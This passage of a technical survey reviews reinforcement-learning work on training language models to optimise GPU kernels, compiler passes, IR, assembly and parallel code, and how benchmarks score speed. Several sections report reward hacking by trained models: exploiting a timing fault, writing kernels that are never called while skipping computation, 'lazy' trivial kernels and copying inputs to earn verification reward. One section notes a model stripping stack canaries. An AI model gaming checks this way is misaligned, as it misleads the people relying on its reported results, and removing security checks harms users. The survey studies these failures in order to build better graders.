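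In testing, each model had 128 attempts at each task, spread over 16 conversations of eight turns. Kevin found a correct kernel for 82% of tasks, compared with 56% for QwQ-32B. Taking the best kernel for each task and counting unsolved tasks as zero, Kevin's mean speedup was 1.10×, compared with 0.53× for QwQ-32B. These figures depend on the large number of attempts. In a single conversation, Kevin on average found a correct kernel for 46% of tasks and one faster than PyTorch for 15%, compared with 11% and 3% for QwQ-32B.

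The copy trained on single attempts is a closer comparison because it started from the same model. Like Kevin, it solved 82% of tasks and beat PyTorch on 43%, but its mean speedup was only 0.85×. Kevin's advantage therefore comes from larger gains on some tasks, and part of it could be chance, since there was only one run of each kind and 100 tasks. When both models used their 128 tries on separate first attempts, the single-attempt copy did slightly better, at 0.70× against 0.65×. This suggests that training over several turns mainly taught Kevin to use feedback.

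Longer training made the model unstable. QwQ-32B always starts its reasoning with "Okay,", but from about step 48, more and more responses started with odd phrases such as "Okay Amigos". About 15 steps later, the output began to turn into repetitive nonsense. Limiting the size of each update and changing how the loss accounts for length delayed the breakdown until about step 100.

### Showing the model its earlier programs

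Ordinary GRPO uses measured speedups only to update the model's weights. Li and colleagues also include them in the prompt, a method they call contrastive reinforcement learning. They first trained a model to write working CUDA using programs from other language models, then repeatedly retrained it on its own successful programs. In the final stage, each prompt contains the task, two earlier programs for it, and their speedups. The model must explain why one is faster, describe a plan, and write a new kernel. The new kernel's speedup becomes the reward, and the kernel joins the pool that supplies later prompts.

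The system sorts earlier programs into groups by speed, favours the faster groups, and always draws examples from two different groups, so that the model has a real difference in speed to explain. Selecting examples this way gave a mean speedup of 3.12×. Examples drawn at random gave 2.14×, lower than the 2.41× that plain GRPO reached without examples.

These means depend heavily on a few tasks, one of which had a 120× speedup. The median speedup was 1.42×, compared with 1.33× for plain GRPO and 1.09× before reinforcement learning. To keep the outliers from dominating training, Li and colleagues normalised the rewards and limited them to within 1.5 standard deviations of the mean. After their model learned to exploit a timing fault, they also timed each candidate for 30 minutes on its own GPU, running it and the PyTorch program in random order.

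The 3.12× speedup is an average over all 250 KernelBench tasks, and Dai and colleagues point out that Li and colleagues trained on these same tasks. The result shows that the system can find fast versions of programs it trained on, but it is little evidence that the system can do so for new ones. The comparison with plain GRPO is more informative because both versions had the same tasks. Changing the weights also seems to have helped, since DeepSeek-R1, a general model that saw earlier programs and their scores but had no further training, averaged only 1.41×.

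### Correct kernels that save no time

Training that rewards only correctness does little to encourage ambitious kernels, which may be incorrect. *AutoTriton* (2025) rewarded correct Triton code and gave zero to any program without the marker that declares a Triton kernel. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the released AutoTriton model on Level 2 and found that 30.6% of its kernels were correct and faster than PyTorch, but only 9.2% were at least 1.2 times as fast.

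Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their training, even though they did reward speed. The share of kernels that beat PyTorch (fast_1) kept rising, but the share that reached 1.2× PyTorch's speed (fast_1.2) levelled off after about 100 steps. They attribute this to "lazy optimisation", in which the model replaces a trivial part of the program and leaves the time-consuming part to PyTorch. In one example, it wrote a kernel for a simple summation that took up 0.014% of the program's GPU time, so speeding up the summation could not have made the program noticeably faster. In a better solution, the model's kernels fused most of the operations and accounted for 86% of the GPU time.

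To discourage this, Liu and colleagues added a third term to the reward:

reward = C + C × speedup + C × share

C is 1 for a correct kernel and 0 otherwise, the speedup is capped at 3, and the share is the fraction of GPU time spent in kernels the model wrote.

Suppose a lazy kernel runs at 1.0× and an ambitious one, covering 86% of the GPU time, runs at 1.2×. Without the third term, their rewards are 2.0 and 2.2, so the ambitious approach has a higher expected reward only if it produces a correct kernel more than 91% of the time. With the third term, the ambitious kernel's reward rises to 3.06, and the required success rate falls to 65%. However, the third term can also favor slower code. A kernel that covers the whole program but runs at 0.8× gets a reward of 2.8, more than the lazy one. Near 1×, the speedup term and the third term are about the same size, although Liu and colleagues argue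 that the speedup term dominates.

They also filter the attempts used for training. They drop every attempt with a share below 30%, keep every attempt above 40%, and keep those in between with a probability that rises with the share.

Before changing the reward, the researchers tested another explanation for the plateau. The software that generates text and the software that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities, which can make training unstable. Discarding attempts where the two disagreed made training steadier but did not raise the fast_1.2 plateau, which rose when the researchers added the share term and the filter.

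Some lazy optimisation may be sensible given the model's limits. Even in the 86% example, the model left a convolution to PyTorch. During training it had tried to write convolutions in Triton, but it could not match NVIDIA's library.

Other attempts did none of the required work. The model would write a Triton kernel, never call it, and skip the computation in one of PyTorch's operating modes, so that the program looked fast. Liu and colleagues made their grader record which kernels ran and mark an attempt as wrong if none did. In a training run without this check, the fast_1 score stalled after about 50 steps. The researchers applied the check when scoring the runs trained with and without it, so the stall shows that fake speedups held back real learning as well as inflating the reward.

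### Leaving an attempt out of its own average

Liu and colleagues also changed how GRPO calculates the advantage, comparing each attempt with the mean of the others (the leave-one-out method) instead of the mean of the whole group. In the earlier group of four attempts that earn 0, 0, 0 and 2, GRPO gives the success an advantage of only 1.5 (before any division by the standard deviation), because its own reward raises the group mean to 0.5. With the leave-one-out method, the success is compared with a mean of 0, so its advantage is 2.0. Each failure gets −0.67 instead of −0.5.

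For a group of N attempts, this multiplies every advantage by N/(N − 1), which is 4/3 here. Liu and colleagues argue that the change helps rare successes, but it also increases the penalties for failures by the same factor. If every group had the same size, the effect would be much like taking slightly larger training steps.

The method matters more when group sizes vary. In Dr. Kernel's training, the model makes 16 attempts at a task over up to three turns, and some end early or run out of space. The factor is 1.07 for a group of 16 and 1.33 for a group of four, so ordinary GRPO gives too little weight to later turns that few attempts reach.

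The leave-one-out version had a higher fast_1 score on Level 2 at every turn, and the GRPO version stopped improving after about 200 steps. That is a large effect for such a small correction, so it would take repeated runs to tell how much of it was chance.

### Imitation first, then reinforcement

Liu and colleagues first trained their model to imitate 8,000 conversations in which GPT-5 wrote and revised Triton kernels over five turns, then trained it with reinforcement learning. Comparing the final model with the original would combine the gains from both stages, so they also report scores after imitation alone. On Level 2, the 8-billion-parameter model's fast_1.2 score rose from 5.6% after imitation to 20.0% after reinforcement learning.

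In *daVinci-kernel*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) repeated both stages and found a much smaller gain. The table gives the percentage of Level 2 kernels that were correct and reached each speed, after imitation and then after reinforcement learning.

| Model | fast_1 | fast_1.2 | fast_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, Liu and colleagues | 8.8 → 46.0 | 5.6 → 20.0 | 0.4 → 1.5 |
| 8B, rerun by Fu and colleagues | 11.8 → 26.8 | 8.6 → 9.4 | 3.5 → 2.0 |
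| 14B, rerun by Fu and colleagues | 20.9 → 58.5 | 12.4 → 18.1 | 4.1 → 4.1 |

In all three rows, reinforcement learning greatly increased the number of kernels that beat PyTorch at all. Its effect at the 1.2× speedup threshold ranged from under 1 point to more than 14, and it added almost nothing at 2×.

The 8B rerun may have been unlucky. Fu and colleagues also trained an 8B model with a very similar method for an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system. That model reached 51.6% at fast_1 and 16.5% at fast_1.2. Reinforcement learning probably improves on imitation here, but the 20.0% figure is not a reliable measure of the improvement.

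### Up to 200 turns on one kernel

Dai and colleagues, at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, worked on a much larger scale. They trained Seed1.6, which has 230 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active at a time. The model works as an agent for up to 150 turns in training and 200 in testing, and can edit files, compile code, run tests and measure where a program spends its time.

To get enough tasks, they had a language model combine up to five PyTorch operations into one program, and added some ready-made operations from two public libraries. They removed programs that gave random or constant outputs, or that took less than 1 millisecond or more than 100 milliseconds to run. They also removed any program whose structure was more than 90% similar to a task in KernelBench, the test benchmark. This left 6,000 tasks, 84% of which combine exactly two operations. Many of them still resemble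 the tasks in KernelBench's Level 2.

The reward has four steps:

- −1 for a wrong kernel
- 1 for a correct one
- 2 if it is also more than 5% faster than eager PyTorch
- 3 if it is more than 5% faster than both eager and compiled PyTorch

Dai and colleagues compared this stepped reward with one equal to the measured speedup. The model trained with the stepped reward beat compiled PyTorch on 96.8% of tasks, compared with 60.4% for the other model, while correctness was nearly the same. Another reason they prefer steps is that some programs are much easier to speed up than others, so a raw speedup reward mostly favors the easy ones. Chambon and colleagues also found that coarse rewards beat smooth ones.

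Their first attempt at training collapsed after 17 steps. CUDA makes up less than 0.01% of typical training data, so the model often produced tokens to which it had assigned very low probabilities. For such tokens, tiny rounding errors can greatly change the size of an update. To fix this, the researchers first trained the model on single attempts, then trained it to imitate its own successful agent sessions. Before the main run, they also trained the second model that PPO uses to predict rewards. Training then stayed stable for 150 steps.

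Seed1.6 beat compiled PyTorch on 27.2% of the 250 KernelBench tasks before training and 96.8% after it, using the same tools both times. The geometric mean speedup of its correct kernels over compiled PyTorch rose from 0.69× to 2.11×. The paper's results table shows the trained model beating compiled PyTorch on 97%, 100% and 90% of tasks at Levels 1, 2 and 3, but its abstract lists 100%, 100% and 92%.

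For each task, Dai and colleagues count the fastest correct kernel from the whole session. This favours lucky timings, but they are unlikely to explain an average speedup of 2.11×. Some of the speedup comes from lower precision. On one Level 3 task, the agent switched matrix multiplications and convolutions to TF32, a number format that runs faster but rounds more coarsely. The grader accepts errors of about 1%, so this counts as correct, but not every user would accept the loss of precision.

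### A library of techniques

The techniques a model discovers during training are usually stored only in its weights. Fu and colleagues also store them as written notes, each with a description and sample code. One model plays three roles, which reinforcement learning trains together. The selector chooses up to three notes that suit the task from 20 found by a keyword search. The programmer writes and revises the kernel, and the summariser turns a successful session into a new note.

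To test a note, the programmer tries the same task again with the note in its prompt. The note enters the library only if the first kernel from this retry is at least 1.2 times as fast as both PyTorch and the first kernel from the original session. Each training task gets 16 attempts, four without notes and four with each of three different selections of notes. The selector receives a higher reward when its notes lead to better kernels.

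On Level 2, the 14B version reached 70.6% at fast_1 and 27.1% at fast_1.2, compared with 58.5% and 18.1% for the rerun of Dr. Kernel. On Level 3, the 14B version reached 32.2% and 7.3%, compared with 22.1% and 2.8% for the rerun.

In an ablation, Fu and colleagues withheld the notes during testing, and the 14B model's fast_1.2 score on Level 2 fell from 27.1% to 21.2%, slightly below the 22.0% of a model that had never used notes. Training with notes therefore did not improve the model's performance without them, and the advantage seems to come from the library of notes. This is not a drawback if the model always has the library, but it matters when judging whether training has improved the model itself.

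The 8B results are less clear. The version that never used notes scored higher at fast_1 on Level 2, by 51.6% to 44.8%, but lower at fast_1.2, by 16.5% to 22.1%. Fu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is enough to find some speedup and that the notes help with larger ones.

### Training a second model to set the tasks

A task teaches the model most when it succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KernelZero*, train one model, the Proposer, to write such tasks for another, the Coder. Both start from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The Proposer receives two or three PyTorch operations that often occur together in real programs and writes a program that uses them. The Coder then tries five times to write a kernel for it. If it succeeds on a fraction q of these attempts, the Proposer's reward is

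1 − 2 × |q − 0.5|

This is zero if the Coder always succeeds or always fails, and highest when it succeeds about half the time. A program that doesn't run earns −1. In each of four rounds, the two models take turns training for 20 steps each.

The Coder earns 1 for a correct kernel and 0 for a wrong one. If at least half the attempts at a task are correct, the correct kernels also earn a speed bonus, from 0 for the slowest to 0.1 for the fastest. This is meant to make the model reliable at a task before rewarding it for speed.

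Because Ke and colleagues divide by the standard deviation, even this small bonus has a full-sized effect when all five attempts are correct. The fastest kernel gets the same bonus whether it leads by 1% or by 100%. Their grader times each kernel only three times after two warm-up runs, so when all five attempts are correct, the model may often be learning from noise.

KernelZero's headline scores measure correctness only. In CUDA, 75.8% of single attempts on Level 1 and 69.6% on Level 2 were correct, but only 17.6% and 2.4% were both correct and faster than eager PyTorch. In Triton, correctness was similar, at 77.2% and 72.5%, but 43.9% and 65.4% of attempts were also faster than PyTorch. Ke and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of matching NVIDIA's libraries with hand-written CUDA, and to Triton's compiler, which handles much of the optimisation. They also forbid the Coder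 from calling those libraries, whereas CUDA Agent could use them for matrix multiplications and convolutions.

Most of the gain in correctness came before reinforcement learning. The original model's CUDA kernels were correct 6.5% of the time on Level 1. Training it to imitate 42,454 examples from gpt-oss-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, raised this to 70.6%, and reinforcement learning added another 5.2 points. On Level 2, imitation raised correctness from 0.4% to 59%, and reinforcement learning added 10.6 points.

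Ke and colleagues tested the Proposer's contribution by freezing it after 40 steps while the Coder kept training. Compared with freezing the Proposer, continuing to update it raised CUDA correctness on Level 2 from 64.4% to 69.6%, but raised the share of kernels faster than PyTorch only from 2.0% to 2.4%.

The speed bonus also had a small effect. Without it, 9.75% of single attempts across Levels 1 and 2 were correct and more than 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch. When the bonus applied only to tasks where at least 90% of attempts were correct, that share rose to 11.0%, while overall correctness fell from 74.85% to 73.15%. A gain of 1.25 points on 200 tasks is too small to confirm with one run of each version.

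## Training runs on compiler passes, assembly and parallel code

A model that writes GPU kernels can write any code, so a grader has to check whether each result is correct. Other training runs give the model less freedom. In some, it only chooses among changes that a compiler already implements, and the compiler keeps the program correct. In others, it rewrites code and must either have a proof that the behaviour hasn't changed or just pass tests. More freedom allows larger gains but makes mistakes harder to rule out.

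### Choosing the order of compiler passes

LLVM, the compiler system behind Clang, translates a program into an intermediate representation (IR), a simple language between source code and machine instructions. It then runs a series of passes that rewrite the IR, and their order affects the result. Suppose a program calls a small function with the constant 3. One pass can replace the call with a copy of the function's body, and another can do arithmetic on constants in advance. If the copying pass runs first, the arithmetic pass may reduce the whole call to a single number. If the arithmetic pass runs first, there is nothing for it to calculate. Trying every order is impossible because 124 passes can form about 10²¹ different sequences of ten.

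In *Compiler-R1*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models to choose sequences from 124 LLVM passes and -Oz, the preset for small code. They aimed to reduce the number of IR instructions, which is not the same as making code faster. Unrolling a loop, for example, adds instructions but can save time.

The model sees 56 statistics about a program, such as its numbers of loads and branches, instead of the code. It proposes a sequence and calls a tool that compares the resulting instruction count with that of -Oz. If the sequence doesn't beat -Oz, the model calls a second tool, which searches for a better one. If the search also fails, the model answers -Oz. Training started with imitation of 800 example sessions and continued with reinforcement learning on about 19,000 more. The reward was

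reward = w_f × format + w_a × answer

The format part is 1.5 if the session follows the prescribed steps and 0 otherwise. The answer part is proportional to the share of instructions removed from the unoptimised program. w_f and w_a weight the two parts.

The final results compare the model with -Oz, but a reward for beating -Oz would give the model little to learn from at first. Suppose a program has 1,000 instructions and -Oz reduces it to 500. Pass sequences that leave 700, 600 and 520 instructions all lose to -Oz, so they would all get a reward of zero. Measured against the unoptimised program, they score 30%, 40% and 48%, so the reward ranks them. Pan and colleagues call this a denser signal. However, it is denser only if the -Oz reward gives every losing sequence zero. If that reward could be negative, the three sequences would score −40%, −20% and −4%, with gaps in the same proportions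 as before. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, both rewards would then produce the same advantages, apart from any effect of the format reward.

The 7-billion-parameter model reduced instruction counts by an average of 8.46% relative to -Oz over seven collections of test programs. One collection's 22.44% reduction raises this average, which is 6.1% for the other six. OpenTuner, a conventional search program, averaged 6.09% and took 200 seconds per program, compared with 26 for the model.

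A copy trained only to imitate good sequences averaged 4.66%, even when the researchers kept the best of 40 attempts. With one attempt, its programs had 14.78% more instructions than those from -Oz. This copy had no tools, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the search tool. The 3-billion-parameter model's results suggest that the tool matters a lot. That model often skipped the required check and went straight to the search, yet it averaged 5.12%, compared with 3.87% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that followed the steps far more often.

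Reinforcement learning improved the model's tool use. The 7-billion-parameter model completed the prescribed steps on 9.50% of programs after imitating the 800 sessions, and on 96.71% after reinforcement learning. When a session fails, the system uses -Oz. A bad choice of passes can miss a possible improvement, but it should not break the program, because every pass is meant to preserve behaviour.

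### Writing a script for the compiler

A GPU optimisation script gives the model more control. It lists transformations in order and sets their details, such as how to cut a loop into tiles and divide the work among threads. In *How to Train Your Little Dragon*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write such scripts for TVM, a compiler for neural networks. The model learned to construct scripts for unoptimised kernels and to refine existing ones.

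TVM can find good scripts by itself, by trying many and timing the promising ones. The researchers ran this search on 54,116 workloads and trained the model to imitate the results. They then used GRPO, with eight attempts per task and a reward that rises in stages:

- 0 for a script that TVM cannot read
- 0.05 to 0.10 for a readable script that TVM cannot fully apply
- 0.15 for a script that TVM can apply but not compile
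- 0.35 for a kernel that compiles but gives wrong output
- 1 plus a speed bonus for a correct kernel

For construction, the bonus is 0.30 × u, where

u = log(default time / new time) / log(default time / reference time)

The default time comes from TVM's standard GPU settings, and the reference is a fixed, faster time for the same task. With a default of 100 microseconds and a reference of 10, a kernel that takes 50 microseconds has a u of 0.301, and one that takes 49 has 0.310. The researchers round u down to a multiple of a step size that depends on the timing noise. With steps of 0.1, both kernels get 0.3, so the 2% timing difference does not change the bonus.

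The table shows the percentage of outputs that met each standard on 116 construction tasks and 194 refinement prompts that were not used in training.

| Standard | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Construction: correct | 89.33 | 91.27 |
| Construction: correct and over 2× the default speed | 84.16 | 89.33 |
| Construction: correct and over 10× the default speed | 64.98 | 77.69 |
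| Refinement: correct | 91.95 | 92.01 |
| Refinement: correct and at least 2× the given script's speed | 37.24 | 59.28 |

Imitation accounted for nearly all of the model's correctness, and reinforcement learning mainly made the kernels faster. Before either training stage, only 8.12% of the model's refined scripts were correct.

TVM's default settings are a weak baseline, so a tenfold speedup over them is less impressive than it sounds. The median correct kernel from the final model's first attempts was 71.8 times as fast as the default. TVM's own search is a stronger baseline. On one matrix multiplication with 8-bit numbers, the model's kernel was 585 times as fast as the default and the search's was 374 times as fast, which makes the model's kernel about 1.6 times as fast as the search's. The model took 1.24 minutes, compared with 50 for the search, but its time excludes the searches that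 produced the training data.

Tang and colleagues also report that their model beat much larger ones, including Claude Opus 5, which wrote correct kernels 64.01% of the time. But for that task the larger models wrote complete kernels from PyTorch code, while the trained model wrote scripts, so the comparison is weak evidence about the training method.

TVM rejects illegal transformations, but a script can pass this check and still produce wrong results, as the 0.35 stage of the reward shows. The final check compares the transformed program with the original on one randomly generated test case per workload.

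### Rewriting code under a formal check

In *LLM-VeriOpt*, Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrite LLVM IR directly, one function at a time. They checked each result with Alive2, a tool that translates both versions of a function into logical formulas and tries to prove that they behave the same. Alive2 can find a proof, find an error in behaviour, reject the code as invalid, or reach no conclusion.

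A proof can catch mistakes that tests miss. Suppose a model speeds up x / 2, where x is a signed integer, by shifting the bits of x one place to the right. The results differ only when x is negative and odd. In C, for example, −3 / 2 is −1, but the shift normally gives −2. A test suite without odd negative numbers would accept the change, but a verifier would reject it because its proof must hold for every possible value of x.

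The training task was to match or beat instcombine, the LLVM pass that replaces short groups of instructions with cheaper ones. At first, most rewrites failed the check, so reinforcement learning had few successes to build on. The researchers collected these failures and Alive2's error messages, then trained the model to imitate sessions in which a wrong attempt is followed by an explanation and a correction. The next stage used the reward

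reward = t × (1 + a × (1 + m)) + b

Here t is 1 if the answer has the right format, a is 1 if Alive2 proves it equivalent to the input, and m is 1 if it exactly matches instcombine's output. The last term, b, is the answer's textual similarity to that output, from 0 to 1. A correctly formatted but wrong answer earns less than 2, an answer proven equivalent earns at least 2, and an exact match earns 4. The model also earned reward for correctly predicting Alive2's result on its first attempt.

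Under this reward, an unchanged copy of the input earns at least 2, because it is always equivalent. The final stage removes the incentive to copy by giving zero unless Alive2 proves the rewrite equivalent to the input and the rewrite has a lower estimated running time. When both conditions hold, the reward grows with the estimated speedup, up to a limit.

Copying also distorts the score before training. Alive2 verified 73.2% of the original model's answers on 4,386 test functions, but 56.8% of all answers were copies. Only 16.4% were changed and correct, and 1.2% were improvements. After training, Alive2 verified 89.9% of answers, with copies accounting for only 1.5 points of that share. The verified share rose by about 17 points, but the share of useful rewrites rose much more. The final stage increased the average cut in estimated running time from 38% to 51% without reducing correctness.

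Fang and colleagues report a 2.30× speedup over unoptimised code, compared with 2.39× for LLVM's instcombine pass. The model did better than instcombine on 20.1% of functions and worse on 22.6%. They argue that the model cannot have memorised its wins, because all the example answers came from instcombine. That rules out copying from the fine-tuning examples, but its pretraining data may have included other optimised code. LLVM's other passes may also make some of the same improvements.

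The researchers estimate these speedups by adding up a standard cost for each instruction, without running the program. An instruction inside a loop counts once, however many times the loop repeats, so moving it out of the loop would not improve the estimate. They acknowledge that the method would fail for larger changes such as loop unrolling, but consider it adequate for the small local changes they study.

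### Rewriting assembly under tests alone

Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Assembly Code Performance with Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, also dropped the proof. Their model, SuperCoder, receives a C program and the assembly that gcc -O3 produces from it, and writes faster assembly. The researchers chose 8,072 contest programs that gcc speeds up a lot, with 7,872 for training and 200 for testing. Each program has about nine tests. The expected outputs come from running the original program, so the tests check that the new assembly behaves the same way, whether or not the original solved its contest problem.

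Training with PPO raised the share of programs on which Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed every test from 61.4% to 95.0%, and its average speedup over gcc -O3 from 1.10× to 1.46×. On 200 other programs drawn at random, the trained model passed every test on 93.5% and averaged 1.57×, so the gain does not depend on how the researchers chose the main set. Supervised fine-tuning reached 1.39×, which suggests that much of the gain is possible without reinforcement learning.

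The average speedup counts an output as 1× if it fails to compile, fails a test or runs slower than gcc's version. Wei and colleagues justify this by noting that a user could always go back to gcc's assembly. The average therefore also rises when more programs are correct. For correct programs alone, it works out to about 1.16× before training and 1.48× after. If training had raised only correctness, the overall average would have reached about 1.15×, so most of the rise to 1.46× comes from faster programs.

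An unchanged copy of gcc's assembly passes the tests and scores about 1×. Many of the untrained model's correct answers may have been copies or near-copies, since 61% of its outputs were correct but at least three quarters showed no speedup. Copying cannot explain the trained model's score, because three quarters of its outputs were at least 1.21 times as fast as gcc's. However, timing noise can raise the average, because results below 1× are counted as 1×. If two copies measure 0.96× and 1.04×, they count as 1.00× and 1.04× and average 1.02×.

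The test inputs are also a concern because they come from the same DeepMind collection whose tests Chambon and colleagues found too short to time well. Wei and colleagues average ten runs after three warm-up runs, which reduces random error. But a short C program may still spend much of its time starting up, which should pull speedups towards 1×. A median of 1.42× is surprisingly high under those conditions, so the measurement is worth repeating with larger inputs.

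In an earlier version of the paper, which reports slightly different scores, Wei and colleagues also compared two rewards. The first gives partial credit: −1 if the assembly does not compile, the fraction of tests passed if some fail, and 1 plus a multiple of the speedup if all pass. The second gives the speedup if all tests pass and zero otherwise. The second did better, with 96.0% correct and a 1.47× speedup, compared with 94.5% and 1.38×. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model didn't need partial credit because it already passed on 61% of programs. The difference in correctness is only three programs out of 200, so the speed result is more informative.

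The trained model had learned to edit a compiler's output but could not translate source code into working assembly itself. When the prompt did not include gcc's assembly, none of the code it produced compiled.

### One loop replaced by one instruction

The paper's examples of successful changes come from Claude Opus 4, a larger model without this training, so they show what is possible in assembly but not necessarily what SuperCoder learned. In one example, a C function counts how many bits of a number are 1:

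```
int res = 0;
while (x > 0) {
  res += x & 1;
  x >>= 1;
}
return res;
```

Each pass through the loop adds the last bit to the total and shifts the number one place to the right. For 13, which is 1101 in binary, the loop runs four times and returns 3. The assembly from gcc keeps the loop and needs five instructions for each repetition, or up to 320 for a 64-bit number. Claude's version replaces the loop with a single instruction that counts the bits in hardware:

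```
popcnt %rdi, %rax
retq
```

The new version is correct for every input, but it needs a processor that has this instruction. By default, gcc generates code for any 64-bit x86 processor, including early ones that lack the instruction. Tests on one modern machine would not reveal this requirement.

Claude restructured loops in 68.2% of the test programs, simplified arithmetic in 45.0% and simplified address calculations in 30.5%. In roughly a quarter, it removed the stack canary, a check that stops a program if an overflow has overwritten nearby memory. Without the check, the program runs faster and still passes ordinary tests, but it is less secure. A programmer willing to give up this protection can turn it off when compiling, so a fair baseline would also be compiled without it.

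### Serial and parallel programs from a description

In the work of Nichols, Polasam and colleagues, in *Performance-Aligned LLMs for Generating Fast HPC Code*, the model writes a whole program from a description of the problem. HPC stands for high-performance computing, which includes large scientific calculations. The researchers timed millions of contest solutions in C++, Java and Python and used them to train DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. For a contest problem, the reward is −1 for a wrong program and otherwise

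reward = (median human time / new time) − 1

A correct program earns 1 if it is twice as fast as the median human solution, 0 if it is equally fast, and −0.5 if it takes twice as long. Even a very slow correct program earns more than a wrong one.

Contest code rarely resembles scientific software, so the researchers added 10,000 tasks written by Gemini, each with a fast and a slow solution. These tasks have no tests or measured run times, so a second language model, trained on pairs of fast and slow programs, estimates the reward from the program's text. It picked the faster program in 93% of pairs, but it cannot check whether a new program works.

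The main test was ParEval, a set of scientific programming problems. The table compares four versions of the model on serial problems and on problems that use OpenMP, a notation for dividing work among processor cores. The baseline for both is a serial program, and the OpenMP programs ran on eight cores. "Direct alignment" is a simpler method that trains the model on the pairs of fast and slow programs without generating and running new ones.

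| Result | Original | Imitation | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Imitation, then direct alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial: expected speedup | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Serial: correct (%) | 59.7 | 63.4 | 65.1 | 62.6 |
| OpenMP: expected speedup | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| OpenMP: correct (%) | 21.7 | 44.8 | 48.3 | 46.3 |

Reinforcement learning gave the best result in every row. Its lead over direct alignment is clear for serial speed but small for OpenMP, where most of the benefit seems achievable without reinforcement learning. The share of OpenMP programs that were correct also more than doubled, mostly through imitation. The published speedup formula does not show how incorrect programs are counted, so it is unclear how much the gain in correctness affects the rise in speedup from 1.9 to 4.5.

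The Gemini tasks greatly increased the speedup on parallel code. Without them, the final model's OpenMP speedup was 2.8 instead of 4.5, while its serial speedup stayed at 1.6. This fits the training data, since 60% of the Gemini tasks were based on snippets of parallel code and the contest programs ran on one core.

In an example from the paper, both models write a function that multiplies two lists of numbers element by element and adds up the products. The original model writes a plain loop. The trained model puts this line above it:

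```
#pragma omp parallel for simd reduction(+:acc)
```

The line divides the loop among the cores, lets each core process several numbers at once, and combines the partial sums at the end. This can be much faster on long lists, but on short ones, starting the parallel work may take longer than the loop itself.

### What compilers, proofs and tests certify

| Safeguard | What it supports | What it leaves open |
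|---|---|---|
| Compiler passes | Behaviour stays the same for every program, if the passes have no bugs | Bugs in the passes |
| Equivalence proof | One rewritten function behaves like the original for the inputs the proof covers | Errors in the original; code the verifier cannot handle |
| Tests | The program gives the expected outputs on the chosen inputs and machine | All other inputs, other machines, and security |

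Compilers are generally reliable, but Fang and colleagues found that instcombine quite often makes changes that Alive2 can prove wrong, and they left those cases out of their training data. Alive2 unrolls loops only a certain number of times, so its proof for a function with loops covers only runs within that limit. It also does not check the later step from IR to machine code.

Requiring exact equivalence can be too strict. The parallel loop above adds the products in a different order, which can change the last digits of a floating-point sum. A verifier that requires identical results would reject the loop, while a test that allows small rounding differences would accept it. Parallel code is also harder to test, because a mistake in how threads share data may show up in only some runs. Tests can miss errors in serial code as well. Audits have found incorrect GPU kernels that passed their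 tests.

None of these safeguards shows that a program is faster. The studies with the strongest guarantees of correctness have the weakest evidence about speed. Compiler-R1 counts instructions and LLM-VeriOpt estimates running time, while the studies of assembly and parallel code measure running time but rely on tests to check correctness.

Proofs can be used more widely when combined with other checks. *Compiler-Runtime Co-operative Chain of Verification for LLM-Based Code Optimization* (2026) describes a system that first filters code with quick tests, then tries to prove it equivalent with tools such as Alive2. Where no proof is possible, it adds checks that run with the program. This lets a compiler use optimisations it would otherwise have to discard, but an optimisation only helps if it saves more time than the added checks take.

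## How benchmarks score speed

A benchmark times the programs that pass its tests and converts the timings into a score. The score depends on which tasks the benchmark includes, which baseline it compares each program with, and how it combines the results into one number. Changing any of these can change which of two models looks better, even if both models' programs stay the same.

### KernelBench and fast_p

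KernelBench, the benchmark used for most of the kernel results so far, sorts its PyTorch tasks into three levels, from single operations to whole networks. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) also lists a KernelBench Level 4, whose 20 tasks are more ambitious and come from models on Hugging Face.

Level 2 can be easier than Level 1 because Level 1 kernels are often compared with NVIDIA's tuned libraries, while Level 2 offers more opportunities to fuse operations. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5, 19.5% of its kernels were correct and faster than ordinary PyTorch at Level 1, 46.7% at Level 2 and 21.0% at Level 3. The rate across all 250 tasks in these levels was about 31%, so a paper that reports only Level 2 makes the same model look much stronger.

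These percentages are fast_1 scores. To see how fast_p works, suppose a model makes ten attempts. Four are wrong, three are correct but run at 0.8× the speed of PyTorch, two reach 1.1×, and one reaches 3×. Then fast_0, which counts every correct kernel, is 60%, fast_1 is 30%, and fast_1.2 and fast_2 are both 10%.

The advantages of this way of counting are that wrong kernels automatically lower the score and that one very large speedup cannot dominate it, because 3× and 300× count the same. The drawback is that a small improvement changes the score if it crosses the threshold, while a large one that doesn't cross it has no effect. If both 1.1× kernels improved to 1.25×, fast_1.2 would triple, but if the 3× kernel improved to 30×, none of these scores would change.

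### Ordinary PyTorch and compiled PyTorch

KernelBench usually uses ordinary (eager) PyTorch as its baseline, but users can get more speed by turning on torch.compile, which already fuses many operations. Liu and colleagues scored their models against both. The table gives the percentage of Level 2 kernels that were correct and fast enough.

| Model | fast_1, ordinary PyTorch | fast_1, compiled PyTorch | fast_1.2, ordinary PyTorch | fast_1.2, compiled PyTorch |
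|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.7 | 22.1 | 28.6 | 3.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50.0 | 20.5 | 26.7 | 3.0 |
| Dr. Kernel-14B | 49.2 | 23.5 | 25.6 | 1.9 |
| Dr. Kernel-8B | 46.0 | 20.6 | 20.0 | 0.8 |

Changing the baseline to compiled PyTorch roughly halves the fast_1 scores and removes most of the fast_1.2 scores. More than 90% of Dr. Kernel-14B's wins against this baseline are speedups of less than 20%, and timing noise can create small speedups more easily than large ones.

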